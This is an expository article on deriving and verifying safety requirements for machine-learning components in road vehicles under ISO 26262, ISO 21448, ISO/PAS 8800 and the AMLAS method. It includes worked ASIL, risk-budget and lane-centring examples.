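# Safety requirements for machine-learning components in road vehicles under ISO 26262

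## What ISO 26262 requires and why learned components are difficult for it

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety concerns harm caused by malfunctions in these systems, such as a steering motor turning the wheel by itself or an airbag firing on an empty road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011, for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. Car makers and their suppliers use the standard to decide how much care a part's development needs, and later to show an assessor that they took that care.

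ISO wrote the 26262 standard for hardware and for software that people program. Many vehicle functions now also depend on learned components, which are parts of the software whose function a trained model performs. One example is the neural network that detects cars and pedestrians in an emergency braking system's camera images. ISO 26262 expects every component to have requirements that engineers can trace to a hazard and verify, but requirements for learned components are hard to trace and hard to verify.

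### From a hazard to a software requirement

The standard defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context under "valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and leaves the level to society. The rest of the standard is a procedure for turning this broad definition into something an engineer can test.

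The procedure starts with the item, which is the vehicle system or function under study, such as an automatic emergency brake. Engineers first describe what the item does and where its boundaries lie. Then, in a hazard analysis and risk assessment, they list the ways the item could malfunction and pair each one with driving situations. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night. Each pair is a hazardous event, which the team rates on three scales. Jama Software's *A Complete Guide to Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* (2023) describes the classes roughly as follows.

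| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe to life-threatening, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable; most drivers could prevent injury |
| 3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, to fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
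| 4 | (no such class) | High probability, under most operating conditions | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often a vehicle is in the situation being assessed, not how often the part fails. An unreliable detector therefore does not get a higher exposure rating than a reliable one.

Another table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Adding the class numbers gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, require only ordinary quality management (QM).

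For example, an emergency brake might apply full braking on a motorway with nothing ahead. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is an everyday situation, so exposure is E4. Most drivers behind can brake or steer clear in time, so controllability is C2. The ratings sum to 9, which gives ASIL C. A team that expected dense traffic close behind might choose C3 instead, which would give ASIL D. These ratings are judgements, and *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), from the engineering society SAE, offers a common method and example results for collision hazards of this type.

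The team derives a safety goal, the top-level safety requirement for the vehicle function, from the hazardous event. Here the goal might be that the vehicle shall not brake fully unless a collision is imminent. The goal carries ASIL C. At system level, engineers could turn it into a requirement that the brake controller accept a request for full braking only if camera and radar agree on an obstacle in the vehicle's lane. One of the resulting software requirements is that the camera software shall not report an obstacle in the lane where there is none. Each requirement in this chain inherits the goal's ASIL and refers back to the requirement above it.

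Engineers draw the process as a letter V. The left arm holds the refinements, from the vehicle down to the software unit, the smallest piece testable alone. The right arm holds the tests at each level, from the unit back up to the vehicle. Engineers verify each refinement against the level above and test each finished piece against its own requirements. The records go into an assurance argument, which the standard calls a safety case, that links the safety claims to their evidence.

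Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, lists methods for each stage, such as inspection, static analysis and several kinds of test. It grades each method by ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. At ASIL C, for example, graceful degradation is the only highly recommended way for the software architecture to handle errors. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

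### Random failures and systematic faults

A random hardware failure has a physical cause, such as a memory cell that flips or a solder joint that cracks after years of vibration. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will fail, but they can measure the failure rate across many parts. Part 5 of the standard can therefore set target values for such failures, including maximum rates per hour of operation.

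Software faults, unlike random hardware failures, are systematic. A wrong comparison in a program gives the same wrong result whenever the same input arrives, and once someone finds it, they can remove it permanently. ISO 26262 relies on a prescribed development process, stricter at higher ASILs, to keep the remaining faults rare enough, and sets no hourly rate for them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls this the safety assurance principle.

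A learned model fits neither description well. With fixed weights, it gives the same wrong answer to the same image every time, so the error is systematic in the standard's sense. But its developers expect errors and report them as a rate, as a hardware engineer would. Salay and Czarnecki point out that programmers can eliminate every software error on a known input, so under the standard each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment at all ASILs. A trained model, however, typically fails on some of its test set. Developers could retrain it on the images it got wrong, but those images would no longer be a valid test. Deriving numerical limits raises the question of whether an hourly hardware rate can be applied to a model at all.

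### What a trained network is, and which methods fail for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. For a camera, the input is the brightness and colour of every pixel, and the output may be a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. To set the weights, developers train the network on images in which people have marked the pedestrians. They measure how far the network's output is from the marks, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many times. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) noted in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a leading network may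 have hundreds of millions of weights.

The left arm of the V assumes that each requirement is complete, so that an engineer can check the next refinement against it. Salay and Czarnecki compare two requirements to show where this assumption fails. Engineers can specify "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it, with suitable sensors and signal processing. They cannot do the same for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can give the full conditions for being a pedestrian. Defining a pedestrian as a standing figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head covers most pedestrians but leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Requiring that a pedestrian be less than 8 feet tall is correct but rules out very little. "Leg" and "torso" are also no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

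Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a training set should not be treated as a specification, and their reason seems right. A specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a training set is a finite list of examples that is not guaranteed to represent the inputs a vehicle will meet. Even a representative set can contain few of the dangerous cases, because they are rare. Training also does not count as verification, because it fits the model to the examples, so good results on those examples are not independent evidence.

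Inspection fails because a trained network appears to a reviewer as a long list of numbers, with no logic to follow line by line and check for missing cases, as there is in a program. If a perception model's logic were readable, a reviewer would hardly need a specification to spot errors in it, because every human is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

Unit tests can be run on a neural network, but they provide weaker evidence than they do for conventional code. In conventional code, a programmer who tests one value from a range can often argue that the other values take the same path. That argument isn't available for a network, because a small change to the input can change the prediction. The usual coverage measures don't help either, because they record which statements and branches the tests have exercised, and a single image exercises nearly all the code in a plain feed-forward network.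 Researchers have proposed counting active neurons instead, but a high count does not show that the network will behave properly on new images.

Maintenance is another difficulty. Salay and colleagues note that training the same model twice on the same data can produce different weights. An assessment of one version may therefore not apply to the next, which is a problem for manufacturers that update their software.

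### How much of the standard survives

In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply at the level of the software unit. They sorted these 34 by whether they work for a learned component unchanged, need adaptation, or do not apply. About 40% did not apply, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained model. Techniques that do not depend on the inside of the component, such as testing at boundary values, mostly remained usable. So did fault injection, since a tester can break links in a network or change weights at random.

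The 40% figure rests on one research team's judgement and gives a naming rule the same weight as an inspection. Many of the lost techniques concern programming style, and losing them probably does little harm. However, the highly recommended techniques that still apply unchanged are mostly for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

The 2018 report uses a more informative measure. Salay and Czarnecki list 83 methods (eight coding guidelines would account for the difference from the earlier 75). For each ASIL *a* they compute

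S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods *m* of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method still works under a given condition and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Suppose there were three methods, two of them highly recommended and one recommended, and only one of the highly recommended ones still worked. The score would be 2/5, or 0.4.

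Averaged over the four ASILs, a component with a readable inner structure but no specification scores 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. A component with a specification but an unreadable inner structure scores 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A missing specification therefore rules out about half of both the verification and testing methods, while an unreadable structure rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods.

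A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, and the report gives no score for that case. But a method that works with neither a specification nor a readable model must also work when only one of them is missing. The combined score therefore can't exceed either of the other two scores, so it is at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing, and may well be lower.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose replacements. The first is a decision gate that requires developers to use programmed software instead of a learned model if it can acceptably meet the safety requirement. Programmed software might be acceptable for detecting obstacles but not pedestrians. Where it is not acceptable, they replace the complete specification with two documents. One is the strongest partial specification of behaviour that the team can write, such as the height limit, or the rule that a pedestrian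 stays a pedestrian when the image shifts by one pixel. The other specifies the data for training and testing. Reviewers then check that the two documents together adequately cover the range of inputs.

All of this assumes that the model is one component of a conventional architecture. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs, in which one network goes from raw sensor data to steering commands, because these have no stable components that engineers could assign requirements to.

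### What Swedish industry made of it

Two Swedish studies put the same questions to practitioners. In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) started from the 34 unit-level methods, 27 of which the standard highly recommends at ASIL D. The earlier team had judged that seven of these need adaptation, including inspection, static code analysis and branch coverage. Two functional safety experts commented on each. Both would place requirements on the network's training and architecture instead of on the finished network, so that reviewers inspect the training tools rather than the weights. They also cared more about how strongly the output reacts to small disturbances than about branch coverage.

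Two interviews are weak evidence, and the classification is not settled. The seven methods include back-to-back comparison testing, in which engineers run a model and the code generated from it on the same inputs, but Salay and Czarnecki rule that method out for learned components.

Borg and colleagues held six workshops with partners that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The participants used the simple example of a camera that detects animals on the road. The vehicle may hit an animal that the classifier misses, or it may brake hard for one that is not there and be struck from behind, which is the hazard rated ASIL C above. The participants could not say whether ISO 26262 should treat the neural network as a software unit or as a larger component. They also did not know what complete test coverage means for a network, or which accuracy measures belong in its requirements.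 They asked whether a misclassification might count as a hardware failure and, if so, whether the hardware target values would apply to it.

A survey of 49 practitioners, most of them in Europe, accompanied the workshops in the summer of 2017. Twenty-nine said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning, while ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents were a convenience sample, only 20 worked mainly in the automotive field, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey is good evidence that industry was unsure how to proceed, but much weaker evidence about which remedies work.

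Borg and colleagues concluded that new standards were needed and that incremental updates to ISO 26262 would probably not close the gap. They favoured simulated test cases and a "safety cage", a monitor that checks the network's input and hands control to conventional software when the input looks unfamiliar. More importantly here, they reviewed 64 papers and found no proposed solution to the problem of specifying requirements for a learned component.

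### Six kinds of requirement

Schwalbe and Schels (2020) partly filled that gap in *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems*. They too judged the methods of ISO 26262 insufficient for machine learning, and sorted the alternatives by development phase, maturity and applicable model types. Their survey yields six categories of requirement, which the false-obstacle example can illustrate.

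Data representativity requires the training and test images to reflect the conditions the function is designed for (its operational design domain) and how often those conditions occur. If the brake is to work on motorways at night, the images must include motorways at night. Safety-related performance concerns the errors that lead to the hazard, so a false obstacle in the vehicle's own lane counts for much more than one in a distant field. Robustness requires the output to stay acceptable when the input varies within stated limits, for instance because of raindrops on the lens. Fault tolerance requires the component to behave safely even when something breaks, such as a row of camera pixels.

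The remaining two categories, plausibility and experience of known faults, do not start from measurement. Under plausibility requirements, outputs must obey rules that people already know. For example, a car does not jump ten metres sideways between two frames, so a detector that reports such a jump is wrong even if no test image covered the case. Experience of known faults is based on how similar models have failed before, such as by giving high confidence to wrong answers.

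The six fall into three groups. The performance group contains safety-related performance, robustness, fault tolerance and representativity. Representativity, which concerns the data, belongs there because a measured error rate only holds for conditions like those in the test set. Plausibility falls under knowledge, and known faults fall under experience. The categories overlap, since a requirement about rain can concern robustness, data or past failures, depending on who writes it.

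The Salay analyses and the Swedish studies used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The complaint that no standard deals with learned components is now out of date, because ISO 21448 covers harm without any malfunction and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The papers' diagnosis has held up better, because a pedestrian is no easier to specify than before. Their grouping also remains useful, and after the choice of standards is explained, the discussion below follows it, covering performance first, then knowledge, then experience.

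## Deciding which standards the requirements must meet

Before a team can write requirements for a learned component, it has to decide what could cause each hazard, because three ISO documents deal with different causes. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with functional insufficiencies, where the specification or performance of a function falls short and someone may get hurt even though nothing has broken. Engineers call this field SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with learned models and their data. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs.

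### Three missed pedestrians

Suppose an emergency braking system relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images. If the network misses a pedestrian, the vehicle fails to brake, and the remedy depends on why the network missed them.

| Failure | Cause | Where to start | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory cell flips and changes one of the network's weights | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 | The memory shall detect and correct single-bit errors |
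| Glare from a low sun hides the pedestrian's outline | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 | The system shall confirm pedestrians with a second type of sensor when the sun is low |
| The network misses people in wheelchairs because its training images showed none | Property of the learned model | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 | The training and test data shall contain a stated number of wheelchair users |

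The memory fault is an ordinary hardware failure, even though the damaged number belongs to a neural network. But its effect is harder to predict than in a conventional program. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) forced single bits of input data to stick at 0 or 1 in a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the network's estimates least. Faults in the voltage data changed the estimates most. Ranking the faults by the size of the data error would therefore have given the wrong order for their effect on the estimates.

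In the low-sun case, every part works as built, but the low sun is the triggering condition that turns a weakness of the network into hazardous behaviour. The team could add a sensor, improve the network, or exclude low sun from the operational design domain.

The wheelchair case is a functional insufficiency whose triggering condition is a wheelchair user in the lane, so ISO 21448 governs the hazard and the acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the data and the model. It may also apply to the low-sun case if the remedy is more training images with glare. Sorting cases by cause therefore helps a team decide which document to start with, but the team can seldom ignore the others.

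Different parts of the component also fall under different documents. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it. A conventional routine that resizes the camera image before the network receives it stays under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system.

### Disputed boundaries

A hazard rated QM under ISO 26262 can still need safety requirements under ISO 21448. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) give the example of a feature that steers on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The feature must work out whether the car is on an approved road (geofence detection), but it may mistake a similar road beside a motorway for an approved one and offer to steer there. They rated this event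 S2, E2 and C2, which sums to 6 and gives QM. Under ISO 21448, the team must assess the remaining risk when severity and controllability are both above zero, even if exposure is low.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, dispute the line between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Their framework supported BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Driving automation is graded from 0 to 5. Up to level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, while at level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request.

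Werling and colleagues find the division workable up to level 2. A lane-keeping system might turn the wheel with more force than any driver can resist, but a simple limiter on steering force, developed to ASIL D, prevents this. The car can still drift gently, which the driver can usually correct. This hazard is typically rated QM, and field tests can show that it happens no more than, say, once in 1,000 hours. At level 3 there is no attentive driver to correct the drift, so perception has to be both free of faults and accurate enough. Engineers then do much of the same work twice under two sets of terms, so Werling and colleagues would merge the activities.

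A similar dispute concerns the distinction between AI and other systems. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that research and standards draw it too sharply. In their example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who steps out between them. This happens because nobody specified that pedestrians may be in hidden areas, and a programmed system would have the same flaw. If the system uses learned models, fixing the flaw also adds a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

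Wheelchair users could be missing from the training images for the same reason. If the specification never mentioned them, collecting more images fixes the model but leaves the specification wrong for the next model. It therefore seems best to follow Nolte and colleagues in analysing hazards once, as vehicle behaviour, before looking for causes under each standard.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 arrives at requirements

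Abbaspour and colleagues list the inputs from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements. For the pedestrian detector they might be:

- the functional and safety requirements that the system design allocates to the AI system, such as reporting a pedestrian in the lane early enough for the car to stop;
- a definition of the input space, meaning the range of scenes, weather and camera conditions the network will meet;
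- AI safety properties, such as robustness and reliability;
- safety analyses of the AI system, for example a fault tree that traces a missed pedestrian back to possible causes;
- functional insufficiencies that turn up in operation, such as a report from the road that the network misses people under umbrellas.

The lifecycle resembles the V-model of ISO 26262. The team begins an assurance argument, writes the AI safety requirements and derives data requirements from them. It links requirements and data so that an engineer can trace either one to the other. The team then trains the model and verifies the AI system on its own before validating it within the larger system. After release, the team monitors the model and must approve any modified version before it goes on the road. The main outputs are the requirements for the model and data, the test results, and the assurance argument that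 connects them.

Skoglund and colleagues mention that a lack of suitable data, poor performance in new conditions or insufficient evidence can prevent an AI system from meeting its requirements. The problem then goes back to the system designers, who can restrict the operating conditions, add a different sensor or build in redundancy. In their battery example, a simple programmed monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. The monitor falls under ISO 26262, and the network keeps only the safety requirements that the monitor cannot take over.

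### A worked example: geofence detection

Abbaspour and colleagues apply the derivation to their hands-off feature, starting with one requirement from the SOTIF analysis: the system shall use diverse sensing to make sure the car is inside its operational design domain. They allocate this requirement to a perception module that combines satellite positioning, camera and radar.

The next requirements come from three safety properties. For robustness, accuracy must not fall by 1% or more under position errors of up to 5 m, noisy images, or light to moderate rain or fog. For reliability, the module must classify the car's location correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. For fairness, accuracy must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads.

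In the safety analysis, the dangerous error is failing to detect that the car is leaving the approved area. The module must therefore compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must start alerting the driver and slowing the car within 100 milliseconds.

Two more requirements address known insufficiencies. The module must check its sensor calibration every ten minutes and continuously compare the car's position with the map. If the position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds, the car alerts the driver and slows to 10 km/h or less. The last step adds measures on board and outside the vehicle. If one sensor stops delivering data for more than 200 milliseconds, the module must rely more on the others. It must also update its map every 24 hours.

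The result is nine requirements, most with testable figures. Abbaspour and colleagues call the list a proof of concept, and some of its figures conflict. At five scores a second, the module makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, but the same requirement allows only one false classification in that time. The two limits agree only if a "false classification" lasts longer than a single wrong score, and the requirement does not define the term. Slowing to 10 km/h on a motorway also creates a rear-end collision hazard that needs its own analysis.

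The thresholds also cannot be derived from an acceptable risk for the vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues instead propose estimating the risk from tests at the end, comparing it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the thresholds if the risk is too high.

### The missing step from vehicle risk to component target

According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken the acceptable vehicle risk down into testable targets, such as error rates, and assigned them to the AI component using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They argue that those two standards do not provide this breakdown for level 3 systems. ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for perception. ISO 21448 suggests a breakdown from level 3 upwards but only mentions the statistical methods it would require. A team might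 therefore know what rate of injuries is acceptable but not how many pedestrians the camera network may miss.

Werling and colleagues recommend their own framework, which combines measured error rates with simulation. BMW's system suggests that a team can do the breakdown, at least for slow traffic jams. But no one seems to dispute Werling and colleagues' description of the gap. Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, also observe that ISO/PAS 8800 takes system-level requirements as given.

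One paper proposes deriving component requirements from what the law and society expect. A team turns these expectations into use cases and scenarios, and specifies how the vehicle should behave in each. It then names the abilities this behaviour needs, such as responding to hidden pedestrians, and derives component measures from them. Every component requirement can then be traced to its origin, but the method doesn't yet give it a numerical value. The paper's case study leaves out the risk figures, and the paper calls for more research on breaking system measures down into component measures.

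The final check in the geofence example is another partial answer, since a team can start with guessed thresholds and correct them. This works only if the tests are large enough to measure very rare events. The team also cannot tell from a bad result which of the nine requirements to tighten.

The objection therefore holds for level 3 and above, where a team must construct its own breakdown and defend it in the assurance argument. It matters less for driver assistance, because a target for the whole vehicle is easier to set and test on the road when there is a driver.

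### CARIAD's proposal for ASILs

ISO/PAS 8800 also does not define how a learned model reaches a given automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), according to *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. The paper proposes adding three lifecycle phases, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it, and setting properties such as robustness and interpretability for the output of each. Teams would then choose methods to test these properties, and a model tested with more effective methods would reach a higher ASIL. The idea of grading test methods by rigour comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which ISO 26262 is based.

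The proposal resembles the way ISO 26262 already grades methods by ASIL, but the grades for conventional methods are based on decades of use, and test methods for neural networks have no comparable record. CARIAD supports the proposal with favourable comments from Volkswagen developers but gives no measurements. An assessor does not have to accept the proposal.

### AMLAS, a method from outside ISO

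The University of York's method for the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) gives more detailed guidance on building the assurance argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a network that detects stop signs.

1. Scoping: engineers describe the component and its surroundings, and allocate safety requirements to it without mentioning machine learning. Here the detector must report a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.
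2. Requirements: they translate these into terms a model can be trained and tested on. The example asks for a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false signs and how well the predicted boxes fit. It must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign.
3. Data: they specify the data and prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
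4. Learning: they train many candidate models, choose one with a good balance between missed and false signs, and record why.
5. Verification: a process independent of development tests the model on difficult images. In the example, testers add artificial fog until the model fails, then compare that level with the fog they expect on the road.
6. Deployment: they install the model on the vehicle's hardware and repeat the tests there, because compressing the weights to fit may reduce performance. They also plan how to monitor the model in use.

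Each stage has a template for part of the argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. The translation in stage 2 needs particular care because a model could reach a precision score of 0.90 with very few false signs but too many missed ones, so the score alone does not guarantee the 95% limit. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to show that its threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

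AMLAS does not close the gap that Werling and colleagues describe either. It assumes that the safety requirements entering stage 1 are correct, and Paterson and colleagues advise combining it with wider guidance such as ISO 21448. They suggest starting from the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that a careful human driver would allow, then considering how many signs the car meets on the way, but they give no figures. For a team working under the ISO standards, AMLAS is most useful for organising evidence. Paterson and colleagues report that Borg's group has used it for a pedestrian emergency brake.

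### The position in late 2026

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a third edition in 2027 that would adapt the software part to machine learning. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) expects it in the second quarter of 2028 and still lists the validation of learned models as a gap. Both are consultancies' forecasts. The working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still excludes the nominal performance of systems, so the third edition will probably leave functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448. The draft also exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. Omnex does not expect a draft of the revised ISO 21448 until late 2028.

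Teams can still use ISO/PAS 8800, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. In March, ISO listed a successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, as a preliminary item, the earliest stage of work on a full international standard. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* would have set general requirements in another publicly available specification, but its ISO status code marks it as an abandoned proposal. ISO may be moving from a specification to a full standard, but teams have no new requirements to work from yet.

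For level 3 and 4 systems, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) also gives guidance on design, testing and the period after release. ISO listed it for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it.

Unlike these ISO documents, regulations bind manufacturers directly. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that AI rules differ widely between markets. UN Regulation No. 157 has set approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, and UN bodies have since worked on wider rules for automated driving. The EU AI Act of 2024 exempts type-approved vehicles from most of its direct duties for high-risk systems, but the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act also defines AI more broadly than ISO/PAS 8800 does. Nolte and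 colleagues point out that a sufficiently complex program of hand-written rules could count as AI under the Act, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers only models that human knowledge does not completely define.

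## Deriving numerical limits for the component from a vehicle hazard

Engineers derive a numerical limit for a learned component from an acceptance criterion, the remaining risk from a hazard that the manufacturer will accept and defend for the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to set such criteria but lets them choose the values. Engineers then divide the accepted risk among the vehicle's parts until those training the model have a limit they can test it against.

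### Choosing the acceptance criterion

One way to set a limit is to compare the vehicle with human drivers. ISO/TR 4804, the forerunner of ISO/TS 5083, calls for a positive risk balance, meaning that the system must be demonstrably safer than the average human driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the US rate for human drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Crash rates vary with road and weather, so the comparison should use people driving in the same conditions. A system that drives only on dry motorways would look good against an average that includes icy country roads. An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt, for instance if fewer car occupants die but more cyclists do. The average alone is therefore not enough, and ISO/TR 4804 also calls for the absence of unreasonable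 risk.

A manufacturer can instead adopt a fixed rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a thousandth of the human rate. They assumed, without measuring public opinion, that society will tolerate far fewer deaths from machines than from people, and took the figure from air bags and aviation standards. Engineers can easily divide a fixed rate among components, but they can't confirm it by driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that confirming a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count would start again after any change to the planning software.

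British safety law instead requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The manufacturer must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk it removes is worth. This principle provides no number to divide, so it can't replace a rate. But the manufacturer may still have to improve a vehicle that has met its rate. For example, the manufacturer should fit a cheap second camera if it would halve the number of missed pedestrians.

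In practice, a team needs a rate for its engineers to use and one of the other two principles to justify it. There is no standard choice, and Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers are still working on how to measure the safety of an automated vehicle as a whole.

### Dividing the accepted risk

For a single hazard, the basic arithmetic is

accident rate = E × m × c × h

Here E is the number of times per hour that the car meets a situation in which it needs the component, m is the chance that the component fails in that situation, c is the chance that the rest of the vehicle does not compensate for the failure, and h is the chance that harm follows.

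Suppose a manufacturer accepts 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour with pedestrians that the camera network misses. A pedestrian steps into the lane once in 1,000 hours, the radar fails to catch one in 100 of the camera's misses, and every uncaught miss leads to a collision. The network can then miss at most 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 0.01, or one pedestrian in 100. If heavy rain affects both sensors and the radar fails to catch half of the camera's misses, the limit drops to one in 5,000. The team must therefore measure the radar's failure rate on the pedestrians that the camera missed, because its record on all pedestrians may be much better.

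Real models contain more situations and more kinds of failure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes combining road hazards with malfunctions to estimate the chance of an accident over a period such as 1,000 hours. Engineers can run such a model backwards to find how reliable each function has to be.

Engineers can record the component's share as a contract that states its guarantees and the assumptions they depend on. The contract for a pedestrian detector might limit the share of pedestrians missed within a stated distance, provided that the camera image has a known quality and a later stage compares the detections with radar. The contract should also require errors to be spread evenly over driving situations, because a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians overall could still miss nearly all of them in one situation.

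*Self-Driving Car Safety Quantification via Component-Level Analysis* distinguishes sufficient from necessary conditions on components. The vehicle is safe with respect to the hazard if a component meets a sufficient condition, and unsafe if it fails a necessary one, in which case the team can stop before paying for road tests. A limit used in an assurance argument must be a sufficient condition under the stated assumptions.

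### The York lane-centring case study

In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found little work that systematically derives requirements for learned components and links them to the vehicle. The same University of York group then worked through an example of such a derivation in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), using a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway.

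The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera image. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers the car. The requirements are as follows.

| Level | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays inside the safe drivable area | Failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
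| Perception | The error in lateral position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames | Failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker extrapolates from earlier detections only briefly | At most 0.94 s |
| Model | Classification accuracy | At least 0.889 |
| Model | Recall, the share of real markings that the model detects | Above 0.910 |
| Model | Precision, the share of detections that are real markings | Above 0.995 |
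| Model | Average squared position error of correct detections | Below "0.66 m" |

A further level, for the learned component, lies between perception and the model.

Shahbeigi and colleagues base their vehicle limit on Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but they set 10⁻⁸ for lane departures, while the earlier figure is 10⁻⁹ for deaths. The two limits would agree if one lane departure in ten killed someone, but the case study does not include this step. The derivation also covers only part of the function's risk. When the US road safety agency NHTSA applied the concept phase of ISO 26262 to a generic lane-centring system, it identified five vehicle-level safety goals.

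The 0.66 m comes from the calculation of the safe drivable area. A car in the centre of the lane has 0.95 m on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m. A car needs 0.94 seconds to move 0.66 m sideways if it accelerates at 3 m/s², the maximum in the case study, for half the distance and decelerates at the same rate for the other half. The 0.94 seconds may come from this calculation, although Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a later paper. In a component requirement, the 0.94 seconds become 94 frames, which implies a camera running at 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers 44 m.

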